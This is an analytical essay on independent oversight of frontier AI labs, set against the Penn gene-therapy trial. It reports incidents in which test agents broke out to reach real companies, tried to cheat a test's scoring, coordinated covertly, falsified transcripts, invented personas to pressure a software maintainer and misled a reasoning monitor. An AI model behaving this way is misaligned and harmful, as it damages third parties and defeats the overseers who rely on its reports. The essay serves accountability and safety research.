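A company that copied the best practice of every rival would have scored 54 percent, so the low marks are not only due to an impossible standard. On governance alone, it would have scored 75 percent, compared with a median of 20 percent. But the criteria reflect SaferAI's own view of good practice, since they follow an earlier proposal that one of the paper's authors helped write.

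The scores also measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. Penn's protocol would probably have scored well on halting, because it required the team to stop after a single severe reaction. A high score is therefore weak evidence of safety, though a low score does show that outsiders have few written commitments to hold a company to.

### Limits and who can change them

An AI framework typically sets thresholds for a model's abilities. When a model crosses one, the company should stop unless it has certain safeguards in place. One of the few numerical thresholds concerns models that speed up AI research. OpenAI set its critical level at a full generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. At critical levels, it committed to "halt further development".

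Most companies were vaguer. Stelling and colleagues found thresholds such as "meaningful uplift" with no indication of how much uplift is meaningful. Elon Musk's xAI said only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". Anthropic and OpenAI also reserved the right to relax their safeguards if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model without them, on the reasoning that one more such model adds little risk.

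Even a numerical threshold does limited good if the company alone takes the measurement. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two and it considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, read the private version and calculated that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

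In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This resembles the Penn team's reports to its IRB, in which severe readings appeared as mild ones. However, Anthropic's best estimate really was below two, and the company let an outside reviewer see the private figures and disagree in public.

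Some critics doubt that outsiders can check such limits, because AI has nothing like a toxicity scale. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as intended, but training may have taught the model only to do well on them. Unlike a virus particle, a model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

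This objection is strong against any reviewer who claims to certify a model as safe, but weaker against more modest checks. A reviewer can confirm without a scale that engineers disconnected a test from the internet, that someone was reading the logs, or that the version under test was the one the company had approved. Penn's ammonia limit was a similar check, since anyone with the laboratory result could have applied it. The trial's toxicity grades were a scale, but they did not predict the reaction that killed Gelsinger. Cotra concludes that companies should disclose more of their evidence, because nobody can develop safety standards from private judgments.

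Laboratories can also rewrite their own limits. Under the policy that Stelling and colleagues scored, Anthropic committed to pause training more capable models if it could not put the required safeguards in place. In February 2026 it adopted a third version of the policy, which dropped the promise to pause regardless of what its competitors did. Anthropic said it would instead delay development if it considered itself ahead in the race and the risk of catastrophe significant. It argued that stopping alone would let less careful developers set the pace. The new version also introduced regular public risk reports, including the August report that METR later reviewed.

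The argument for the change has some merit, and Anthropic made the change openly, whereas the Penn team revised its stopping rule in July 1998 without telling the FDA. But when the FDA learned of that revision, it could hold the team to the original rule. Nobody outside Anthropic had comparable power over its change. California law now requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days, but doesn't require the state's consent.

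### What the law requires laboratories to report

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, was due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The European Union's AI Act creates a general duty to report, and a voluntary code of practice sets the deadlines. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed the code.

| | What to report | To whom | How fast |
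|---|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if someone faces imminent death or serious injury |
| New York | Critical safety incidents | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| European Union | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days for a first report |

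The European reporting deadline depends on the harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death.

California's definition of a critical incident has a gap much like the one between "severe" and "serious" at Penn, which left the subjects' liver readings outside the rules for urgent reports. Three of the definition's four categories apply only if someone has died or been injured, or if a catastrophic risk has caused harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If a model got into a stranger's computer during a test but hurt nobody, the laboratory might not have to report it.

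Large developers must send California's emergency office a summary of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. That is more often than Penn's IRB heard from the investigators, but it is still a review of paperwork. California keeps incident reports confidential and plans to publish only anonymous annual totals, starting in 2027, so other laboratories may learn too little to avoid repeating a mistake.

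Stelling and colleagues note that a company can also face a fine of up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though what legally counts as a violation is unclear. Vague wording protects the company because a commitment to act "as appropriate" is hard to violate.

The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, impose fines and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. This is the nearest equivalent to the FDA's clinical hold. But withdrawing a model from the European market would not stop an American laboratory from testing it or using it internally in the United States.

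### What outside evaluators may read and publish

AI labs gave outsiders some access well before these laws. OpenAI has let independent testers try early versions of its models since GPT-4, released in 2023. Most such tests took place shortly before release and used the final checkpoint, a saved copy of the finished model.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why that is too late. A model can do harm during internal deployment, long before its public release. Much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a tester cannot see by questioning the model. The model may also recognize that it is being tested. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, has an interest in wider access for evaluators, but the first two points are hard to dispute. At Penn, by contrast, the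 RAC reviewed the vector too early. The team later changed both the vector and its route of delivery before treating anyone.

Reviewers then began to examine the company as well as the model. When METR reviewed a 2025 Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic supplied internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies also gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. The companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

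In September 2026, after AI agents had reached outside systems during security tests, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei promised evaluators permanent access similar to that of employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but the details still needed work.

Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had begun working under the new arrangement. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR placed six employees in Anthropic's offices, with company equipment and access to internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to redact certain sensitive material, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

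OpenAI signed up four organizations in November, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI can ask them to redact confidential information or delay publication.

| Evaluator | What it may read | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Internal tools and information, much as an employee could | Its risk assessments, with some redactions |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, for four months | Two reports, including the questions it could not assess |
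| METR, at OpenAI | Checkpoints, test records and monitoring records from one very large training run | Its findings, subject to OpenAI's redactions |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and safety documents, for six weeks | A report on released models only |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | Some of its findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

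None of the published terms lets an evaluator stop a test, a training run or a release.

Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) judged the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but reached the same view of their access. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, also acknowledged that the access was more limited than promised. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves which staff take part.

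The most serious restriction is on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce may study at least one of them but cannot publish the results, so the public will learn nothing from its report about the models that outsiders have tested least. Transluce will, however, give an unredacted report to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. It must first raise any dispute about access or redactions with its contact at OpenAI, but it can go to the committee if that does not settle the matter. This right is valuable because the committee can halt a release. The two IRBs at Penn had the power to halt the trial, but nobody told them what the FDA knew.

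Apollo's agreement with OpenAI deals with a different weakness, which is that people often reveal problems in conversation. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will look for signs that models subvert the controls on them. The team can publish something important that an OpenAI employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence but can't object to a finding just because it is unfavorable.

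A developer's right to redact can still remove much of the evidence from a published review. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the start that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to keep out information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

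Readers of METR's report know that something is missing and roughly what it concerns, whereas Penn's IRB read that there had been "no significant" toxicity and had no sign that a severe result existed. But METR's readers have to trust its judgment on the central question, and METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Giving the full evidence to a second evaluator or a regulator would let them check that judgment without revealing the evidence to competitors.

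Laboratories can fairly object that every additional reader is a security risk. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from that year. In March, attackers stole a key for public AI models and ran up large charges. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security.

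This is a reason to control how evaluators see the data. If they work on the laboratory's premises and equipment, as at Anthropic and OpenAI, the most sensitive files don't have to leave the building. Evaluators also need only the information relevant to their question. For example, someone checking whether staff followed a test's rules has little use for the model's weights, which are the numbers that make up the model and what a thief would most want. Published reports are a harder problem because competitors can read them too.

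Outside reviewers can find failures that a system's builders miss, even though they usually know less about the system. Wilson knew more about adenovirus than the FDA's inspectors did, but the inspectors found failures that his team had missed or explained away. They did so mostly by comparing reports with records.

Something similar has happened in AI. According to METR, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Later, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organization, found several more at OpenAI, also in three weeks. These reviewers needed expertise in the field and access from the companies, but they found weaknesses that the companies' own experts, who had built the monitors, had missed.

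### Who profits and who pays

Reviewers at Penn could at least identify one man's shares and ask him to sell them, but at an AI laboratory almost everyone involved in a release has a financial stake in it. Employees commonly own shares or options, and the company needs revenue from its models to pay for the computers that run them. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic made agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of these agreements run for years. By October, Anthropic was also preparing to list its shares on the stock market, which would bring in more investors with an interest in its growth. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is negligible compared with such sums.

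No firewall could separate an AI company's decisions about risky tests and releases from its financial interests, as one might have done for Wilson, so it is more important that reviewers have no stake of their own. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in a company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially. TechFeed reports that METR accepts free access to models but no money from the laboratories. Donors fund its work, and METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Transluce is not accepting payment for its OpenAI pilot either, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

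Other evaluators have closer commercial ties. Anthropic is also working with Accenture, a large consulting company. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role at OpenAI looked much like contract work, and he cited a report that Goodfire had turned down an offer from OpenAI to buy it for more than $5 billion. A contractor can still do honest work, but a laboratory that pays its evaluators can replace them, just as a drug company can switch to another commercial ethics board.

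An evaluator that refuses payment still depends partly on the laboratory. If it annoys the laboratory, it might lose its access and have little left to offer donors or the public. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that the company controls the terms whether it pays for the review or only invites it. The paper also cites research on the "cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and laboratory staff, who often know one another and think about risk in similar ways. Klitzman's interviews showed the same familiarity on university boards.

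### Proposals for reviewers with firmer powers

As a remedy, Kalkar and colleagues examine the independent verification organization, a licensed body that checks whether an AI system meets set requirements. Before a review, the organization would write down its question, its methods and the evidence it needs. If the company refused to hand over evidence, an arbitrator would make a binding decision. The organization could also report that the evidence was insufficient, so a company could not get a good result by withholding records.

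That last rule would have helped at Penn, where the institute could not produce an original laboratory record of one subject's ammonia test. Under the rule, the missing record would itself have counted against going ahead.

They propose a common fund that would separate payment from selection, so that companies no longer hire their own reviewers. Commercial ethics boards lack this separation. If a finding were disputed, the fund's administrator would choose a second verifier that had taken no part in the original review and pay it from a protected reserve. The fund would not prevent every conflict of interest. Its administrator would have considerable influence over which evaluators stayed in business, and a government or an industry group could try to take control of the fund.

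Several legislatures have taken up parts of the idea.

| Law or bill | Stage | Must laboratories use a verifier? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in July 2026 | Yes, large developers need an independent audit every year from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Enacted in September 2026 | No, it only sets up state approval of verifiers |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted in May 2026 | No, it is a pilot with up to five verifiers |
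| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress in July 2026 | Yes, every six months for very large developers |

The Illinois law goes furthest of those enacted, because it makes audits compulsory and requires auditors to be financially independent of the companies. But the audits are annual, about as frequent as the Penn team's reports to its IRB, and a laboratory can train and release several models in a year. Kalkar and colleagues do not describe any of these measures as giving the verifier power to halt anything.

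They also criticize a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress. Under it, the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, one that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. A threshold that high may be right for a government order to shut down a model, but it would be a poor stopping rule for a test. Penn's protocol called for a halt at the first severe reaction, when nobody was in obvious danger and waiting would have delayed the trial by a few weeks.

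Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that outsiders at most laboratories can ask, warn or publish but cannot halt anything. They want a named person to own each important decision and an outside supervisor to have the authority to stop it. Wilson made a related point about his own team, whose meetings had left everyone informed but nobody clearly responsible. Rosenbacke and colleagues also insist that someone test the supervisor's authority while independent observers watch. The FDA had full power over the Penn trial but had never had to show that it would use that power in time.

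The power to halt AI work carries a risk that a drug regulator seldom faces. When the FDA wrongly halts a gene therapy trial, patients wait longer for a treatment. But if a supervisor wrongly halts one AI laboratory, competitors may overtake it, and they may be less careful. This is a good argument against giving the first supervisor power over a whole company, but it hardly applies to pausing a single dangerous test for a day while someone checks its network connection.

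A bigger difference between AI tests and drug trials is speed. One reviewer could easily have checked the results before each of Penn's 18 infusions, but AI laboratories run so many tests, and increasingly use AI to build new AI, that no outsider could approve every run. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that each laboratory publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check one, so that outsiders can see if checking is falling behind. Reviewers could then concentrate on tests that involve real tools, weak safeguards or a possible route to outside computers, and leave routine ones to automatic checks.

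Their first step is for a laboratory to publish who holds each power, which it can do without anyone's agreement. Their second is a contract that gives an outsider the right to stop a test or release. This would not require a new law, and laboratories already sign contracts with evaluators that specify who may read and publish what.

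## Whether outside review would have stopped the AI tests that reached real systems

Between January and July 2026, AI models broke into the computers of unrelated companies during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google have confirmed cases, and a British government tester reported harmful activity in its own test. Many of the tests were capture the flag exercises, in which the tester hides a piece of data in a made-up network and the model has to break in and retrieve it. Laboratories use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. To measure everything the model can do, they usually switch off the filters that block misuse, so the barrier between the test and the internet is the main protection for outsiders.

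### OpenAI's test and Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. The company ran it in July on several models, including an internal research model that it did not plan to release. The test machines had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software from an internal service that did. Agents, which are copies of a model that carry out a task on their own, used previously unknown flaws in that service to get online. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

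About 700 agents joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

OpenAI had received earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and noticed internet access that the rules did not allow. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the software service to communicate and reach further into the network. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. The agents' activity crashed the service on July 4. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and resumed cyber tests on July 7, but by the next day agents were online again.

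Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, before OpenAI had connected it with the test. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI. After an alert on July 19, OpenAI traced the activity to its own agents, then told Hugging Face on July 20 and the public on July 21. OpenAI acted quickly once it understood what had happened, but about eight weeks had passed since the first signs.

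### Four laboratories and one outside tester

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began the search on July 23, stopped all its cyber tests that day, and by July 24 had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. It notified the affected organizations on July 27 and published its account on July 30. The two organizations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

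All three incidents happened in test environments that Irregular, a security company, had built. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. But the models did have access, which Anthropic attributed to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

In the most damaging incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional target's name. The model got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran during the hour or so it was available. An internal research model broke into a third organization's application but stopped when it identified the target as real.

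Anthropic found a fourth case in August, when it was gathering transcripts for METR to review and discovered a batch that its first search had missed. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after failing to abandon its task. Anthropic disclosed this on September 9, by which time it had widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

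Other laboratories had used Irregular's environments. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was among the models involved, in a case separate from the attack on Hugging Face. The Information first reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another company, and Meta confirmed it on August 5, according to Fortune (2026). Mann wrote in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that the model had also changed the company's internal systems.

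Google's case took the longest to become public. Kerns (2026) reports in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that Gemini entered three companies' servers in May and that Google confirmed this in September, after The Wall Street Journal had published the details. How much of the delay was Google's fault depends on when it found out about the intrusions.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the disclosed incidents to one problem in a single test scenario, which examined whether a model could help a malicious employee steal a company's data. Irregular normally checks that a fictional company name does not match a real one, but it missed the match in this case. This explanation seems too narrow, because Anthropic's three July incidents came from three different scenarios.

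### A government tester's own incident

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given its models internet access. They needed it to download tools, and AISI wanted to measure what they could do under the conditions a human attacker would have. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs across seven models, which the institute carried out to compare two simulated networks.

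In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unapproved actions aimed at real people or organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving the test on July 28, three days after the activity began. Staff ended every run within an hour and, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre the same day. AISI published its account a week later.

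| Test | Internet access the designers intended | Access the models had | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ExploitGym | None, apart from an internal software service | Open, through flaws in that service | July 21, two days after the alert that exposed it |
| Anthropic's tests at Irregular | None | Open by mistake | July 30 for three cases; September 9 for the one from January |
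| Meta's test at Irregular | None | Open by mistake | August 5, after a press report |
| Google's test at Irregular | None | Open by mistake | September, about four months after the event |
| AISI's test | Open | Open | August 4, seven days after detection |

The organizations have said much less about who approved these arrangements. Anthropic and Irregular each describe a shared failure, but neither names anyone who was supposed to confirm the connection was closed. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned how the company authorizes weaker safeguards during tests.

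### A mistaken statement and a misleading one

If a reviewer had asked Anthropic in June whether the models at Irregular could reach the internet, Anthropic would presumably have said no, because it and Irregular both thought the connection was closed. That answer would have been wrong. The Penn team also gave its ethics board a wrong and reassuring answer in 1997, when it entered 0 for the number of subjects with adverse effects, but it had recorded reactions in all three subjects in its own files.

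The Penn report was therefore misleading, whatever the team intended, while Anthropic's answer would have been mistaken. A reviewer can expose a misleading report by comparing it with the records, as the FDA's inspectors did, but this can fail to expose a mistake if the records repeat it. The test plan and the instructions to the model would both have described Anthropic's test as isolated, and the staff would have believed it was. To find the fault, someone had to try the connection or look for outside traffic in the network logs.

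At the start of May, OpenAI's staff could honestly have described the test machines as cut off from the internet. By the end of the month, some staff had seen that they were not. A colleague who hadn't heard about this could then have sincerely assured a reviewer that the tests were isolated, and the company would still have given a misleading answer.

Anthropic later corrected its account of why the models had attacked real systems. In July it wrote that they had believed the systems were part of the simulation. In September it concluded that the models had discounted considerable evidence that the systems were real, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models had written about their beliefs. The correction took six weeks and was easy to find, unlike the Penn team's corrections, which took a year.

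### What each kind of review would have caught

Reviewers reading only the written plans could have caught several problems. AISI's plan combined open internet access with disabled filters, and the agents had no instruction against targeting real people. A reviewer could have questioned that combination. At Irregular, Anthropic's models had no limits on where they could look for the hidden data. Anthropic later thought that clear limits would probably have kept them off the internet. A reviewer who typed the fictional company's name into a browser might also have found the real website.

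OpenAI's plan had a different weakness, which a reviewer could have found by reading it. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and some of these may have been impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the attack. A reviewer could have asked what a persistent model would do when it had no legitimate way to succeed.

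Still, a reviewer from the same field might have approved all of these plans. AISI says its settings were common practice, and the dangers are easier to see in hindsight. And reading a plan could not have revealed that Irregular's connection was open.

Inspecting the actual configuration would have been the surest protection at Irregular. Before a test starts, someone can try to reach an outside address from the test machine and cancel the test if the attempt succeeds. This doesn't require predicting how the model will behave. Someone would need to repeat the check before each test, because Irregular often uses different settings across the thousands of simulations it typically has 48 to 72 hours to run.

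Reading transcripts afterwards is a much weaker check than looking for an open connection, which can be found in any run that has one, even if the model never uses it. Only six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search led to a break-in. A reviewer who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had about a 4 percent chance of seeing at least one of the six. For a 95 percent chance, the reviewer would have had to read roughly 55,000.

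Inspection would have helped less at OpenAI, which had tested its barrier and did not know about the flaws. An inspector who listed every service the test machines could reach would at least have seen that one service was connected to the internet. OpenAI removed that service from the test environment after the attack. At AISI, an inspector would have found that the connection was open, as planned.

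Live monitoring could have limited the damage in all these cases if someone had acted on what it found. OpenAI had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. The company says the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But staff had investigated an alert on June 27, two weeks before the break-in, and let the run continue. The FDA likewise knew of two severe liver reactions at Penn and let the trial continue.

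A stopping rule might have been more useful than another alert. If any contact with a system outside the test had required a halt, and a restart had required an outsider's agreement, the on-call staff would not have had to decide how serious the activity was. OpenAI would also have had to explain the activity to someone with no deadline to meet. The leaders who handled the July crash did not know about the agents' message board, although other employees had seen it. Such an explanation might have brought together what the leaders and those employees knew.

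Like paper review, a monitor can be misled by what it reads. Anthropic tried its newer monitors on the incidents and found that those designed to block actions as they happen worked reliably. Another type, which reviews the model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's written claim that its surroundings were simulated. At OpenAI, METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. Reviewers of AI tests need some evidence that the model cannot write or alter, such as network logs stored elsewhere. Blood tests in the Penn trial were evidence of this kind, because the subjects could not change the results.

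Sharing news of one incident helped expose others. Anthropic found its first three cases within three days of OpenAI's announcement. Nobody noticed the January break-in at the time. If someone had, a warning might have prevented the later cases at Irregular, including Google's in May.

A much shorter delay, between Anthropic's discovery and its notifications, may also have mattered. By Friday, July 24, Anthropic had found that Mythos 5 had published malicious software during a test. The harmful activity at AISI, most of it by the same model, began the next day. In its account, Anthropic mentions notifying Irregular and the affected organizations on Monday, July 27, but not AISI. If Anthropic had immediately called everyone testing Mythos 5, AISI might have closed the connection. The call might also have made no difference, since OpenAI's announcement was already four days old when the activity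 began.

A weekend is shorter than the year for which the Penn team held back its monkey results, but an AI agent can do a great deal in that time. Laboratories cannot rely on public reports to warn one another soon enough. Irregular was well placed to warn several laboratories at once, though it waited for its customers to comment before publishing its account. Irregular's spokesperson would not go into details when The Record asked whether the problem had affected any companies besides those already known.

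### The evidence against relying on outsiders

Outsiders ran most of the tests that went wrong. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) points out that several leading laboratories had trusted the same startup. One company's errors could therefore affect all of them. If each laboratory had built its own environments, some would probably have made mistakes, but they would have been less likely to make the same one.

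Independence from the laboratories did not make AISI's own test safe. AISI is a government body that sells no models, and it had published guidance on isolating tests, but it still failed to foresee what its agents would do with open internet access.

Irregular and AISI were running these tests, so their role was like that of the Penn investigators, not the ethics boards. Their accounts do not describe anyone outside the test teams checking the set-up before the models started. The incidents are good evidence that an outside tester needs a reviewer as much as a laboratory does, but weaker evidence about what that reviewer would have achieved.

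METR's investigation at OpenAI shows the difficulties more clearly. Its team of three spent six days on the premises and received about 1,300 transcripts, each so long that the team had to leave much of the reading to AI agents it described as often unreliable. OpenAI set the dates they could examine. METR acknowledged that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its decisions about the draft, though it stood by its conclusions. A reviewer with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about this, since it wouldn't depend on an invitation.

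Even so, the outside reviews uncovered things the companies had missed when they searched their own files. Anthropic found its fourth incident because it had to assemble records for METR. OpenAI produced a fuller set of transcripts after METR objected that the earlier ones were incomplete.

Simple checks may also become less effective as models improve. Irregular believes that better use of existing safeguards would prevent most incidents like its own, but that this may not hold for stronger models. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a United Nations scientific panel's similar warning that stopping the OpenAI incident offers no assurance that people can keep control of more capable systems. An inspector can find an open connection, but might miss a weakness like the one OpenAI's agents used to get through a barrier that the company's own engineers had tested.

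### What the organizations changed, and who checked

| Organization | Main changes | Outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Stronger isolation, monitoring of tests that give its most capable models tools, and new rules for pausing a run | CrowdStrike, a security company, helped to validate the findings; METR studied the agents' behavior but not the remedies |
| Anthropic | Software that blocks escape attempts as they happen, and required practices for outside testers | METR agreed to investigate the incidents for eight weeks, with a possible extension |
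| AISI | Tighter internet controls, live monitoring and checks that each task has a legitimate solution | AISI planned a review by METR |
| Irregular | Repeated checks of fictional names, more reading of logs by people, and an internal team to challenge its assumptions | Its account mentions no outside check of the changes |

OpenAI's most useful change may be its new rule for severe alerts. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. On June 27 the run continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it, whereas the new rule treats uncertainty as a reason to stop. But OpenAI's own employees still make the decision, and Penn's stopping rule was also strict on paper but not in practice.

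Two internal OpenAI bodies, the Safety Advisory Group and the Safety and Security Committee, reviewed the remedies. METR did not check the remedies or see OpenAI's report before publication. OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring would have given a day's warning is therefore the company's own assessment of a system it had improved with hindsight.

Anthropic acknowledged that it had largely relied on the configuration of the test environment as its only layer of defense. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company now asks every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify the isolation before each evaluation. It also asks them to have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test, and to tell the model directly which systems it must not touch. Anthropic resumed outside cyber tests on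 these terms. The terms address what went wrong at Irregular, but unless someone else sees the result of the isolation check, the only assurance is the tester's written promise to do it.

The models have improved, but not enough to make containment less important. In Anthropic's simulation of a faulty test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for two newer models. Anthropic cautions that a simulation may not predict how the models would behave on the real internet.

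The fault lay in Irregular's environment, so Meta and Google depended first on Irregular to fix it. Irregular disabled the affected test and reviewed its logs. Meta was also investigating and planned to publish more once it had established the facts, according to *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* (Ticong, 2026).

AISI already had fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations and is now adding them to its simulated networks. Its staff must justify internet access for a test instead of granting it by default, so a reviewer can question that specific decision before the test begins.
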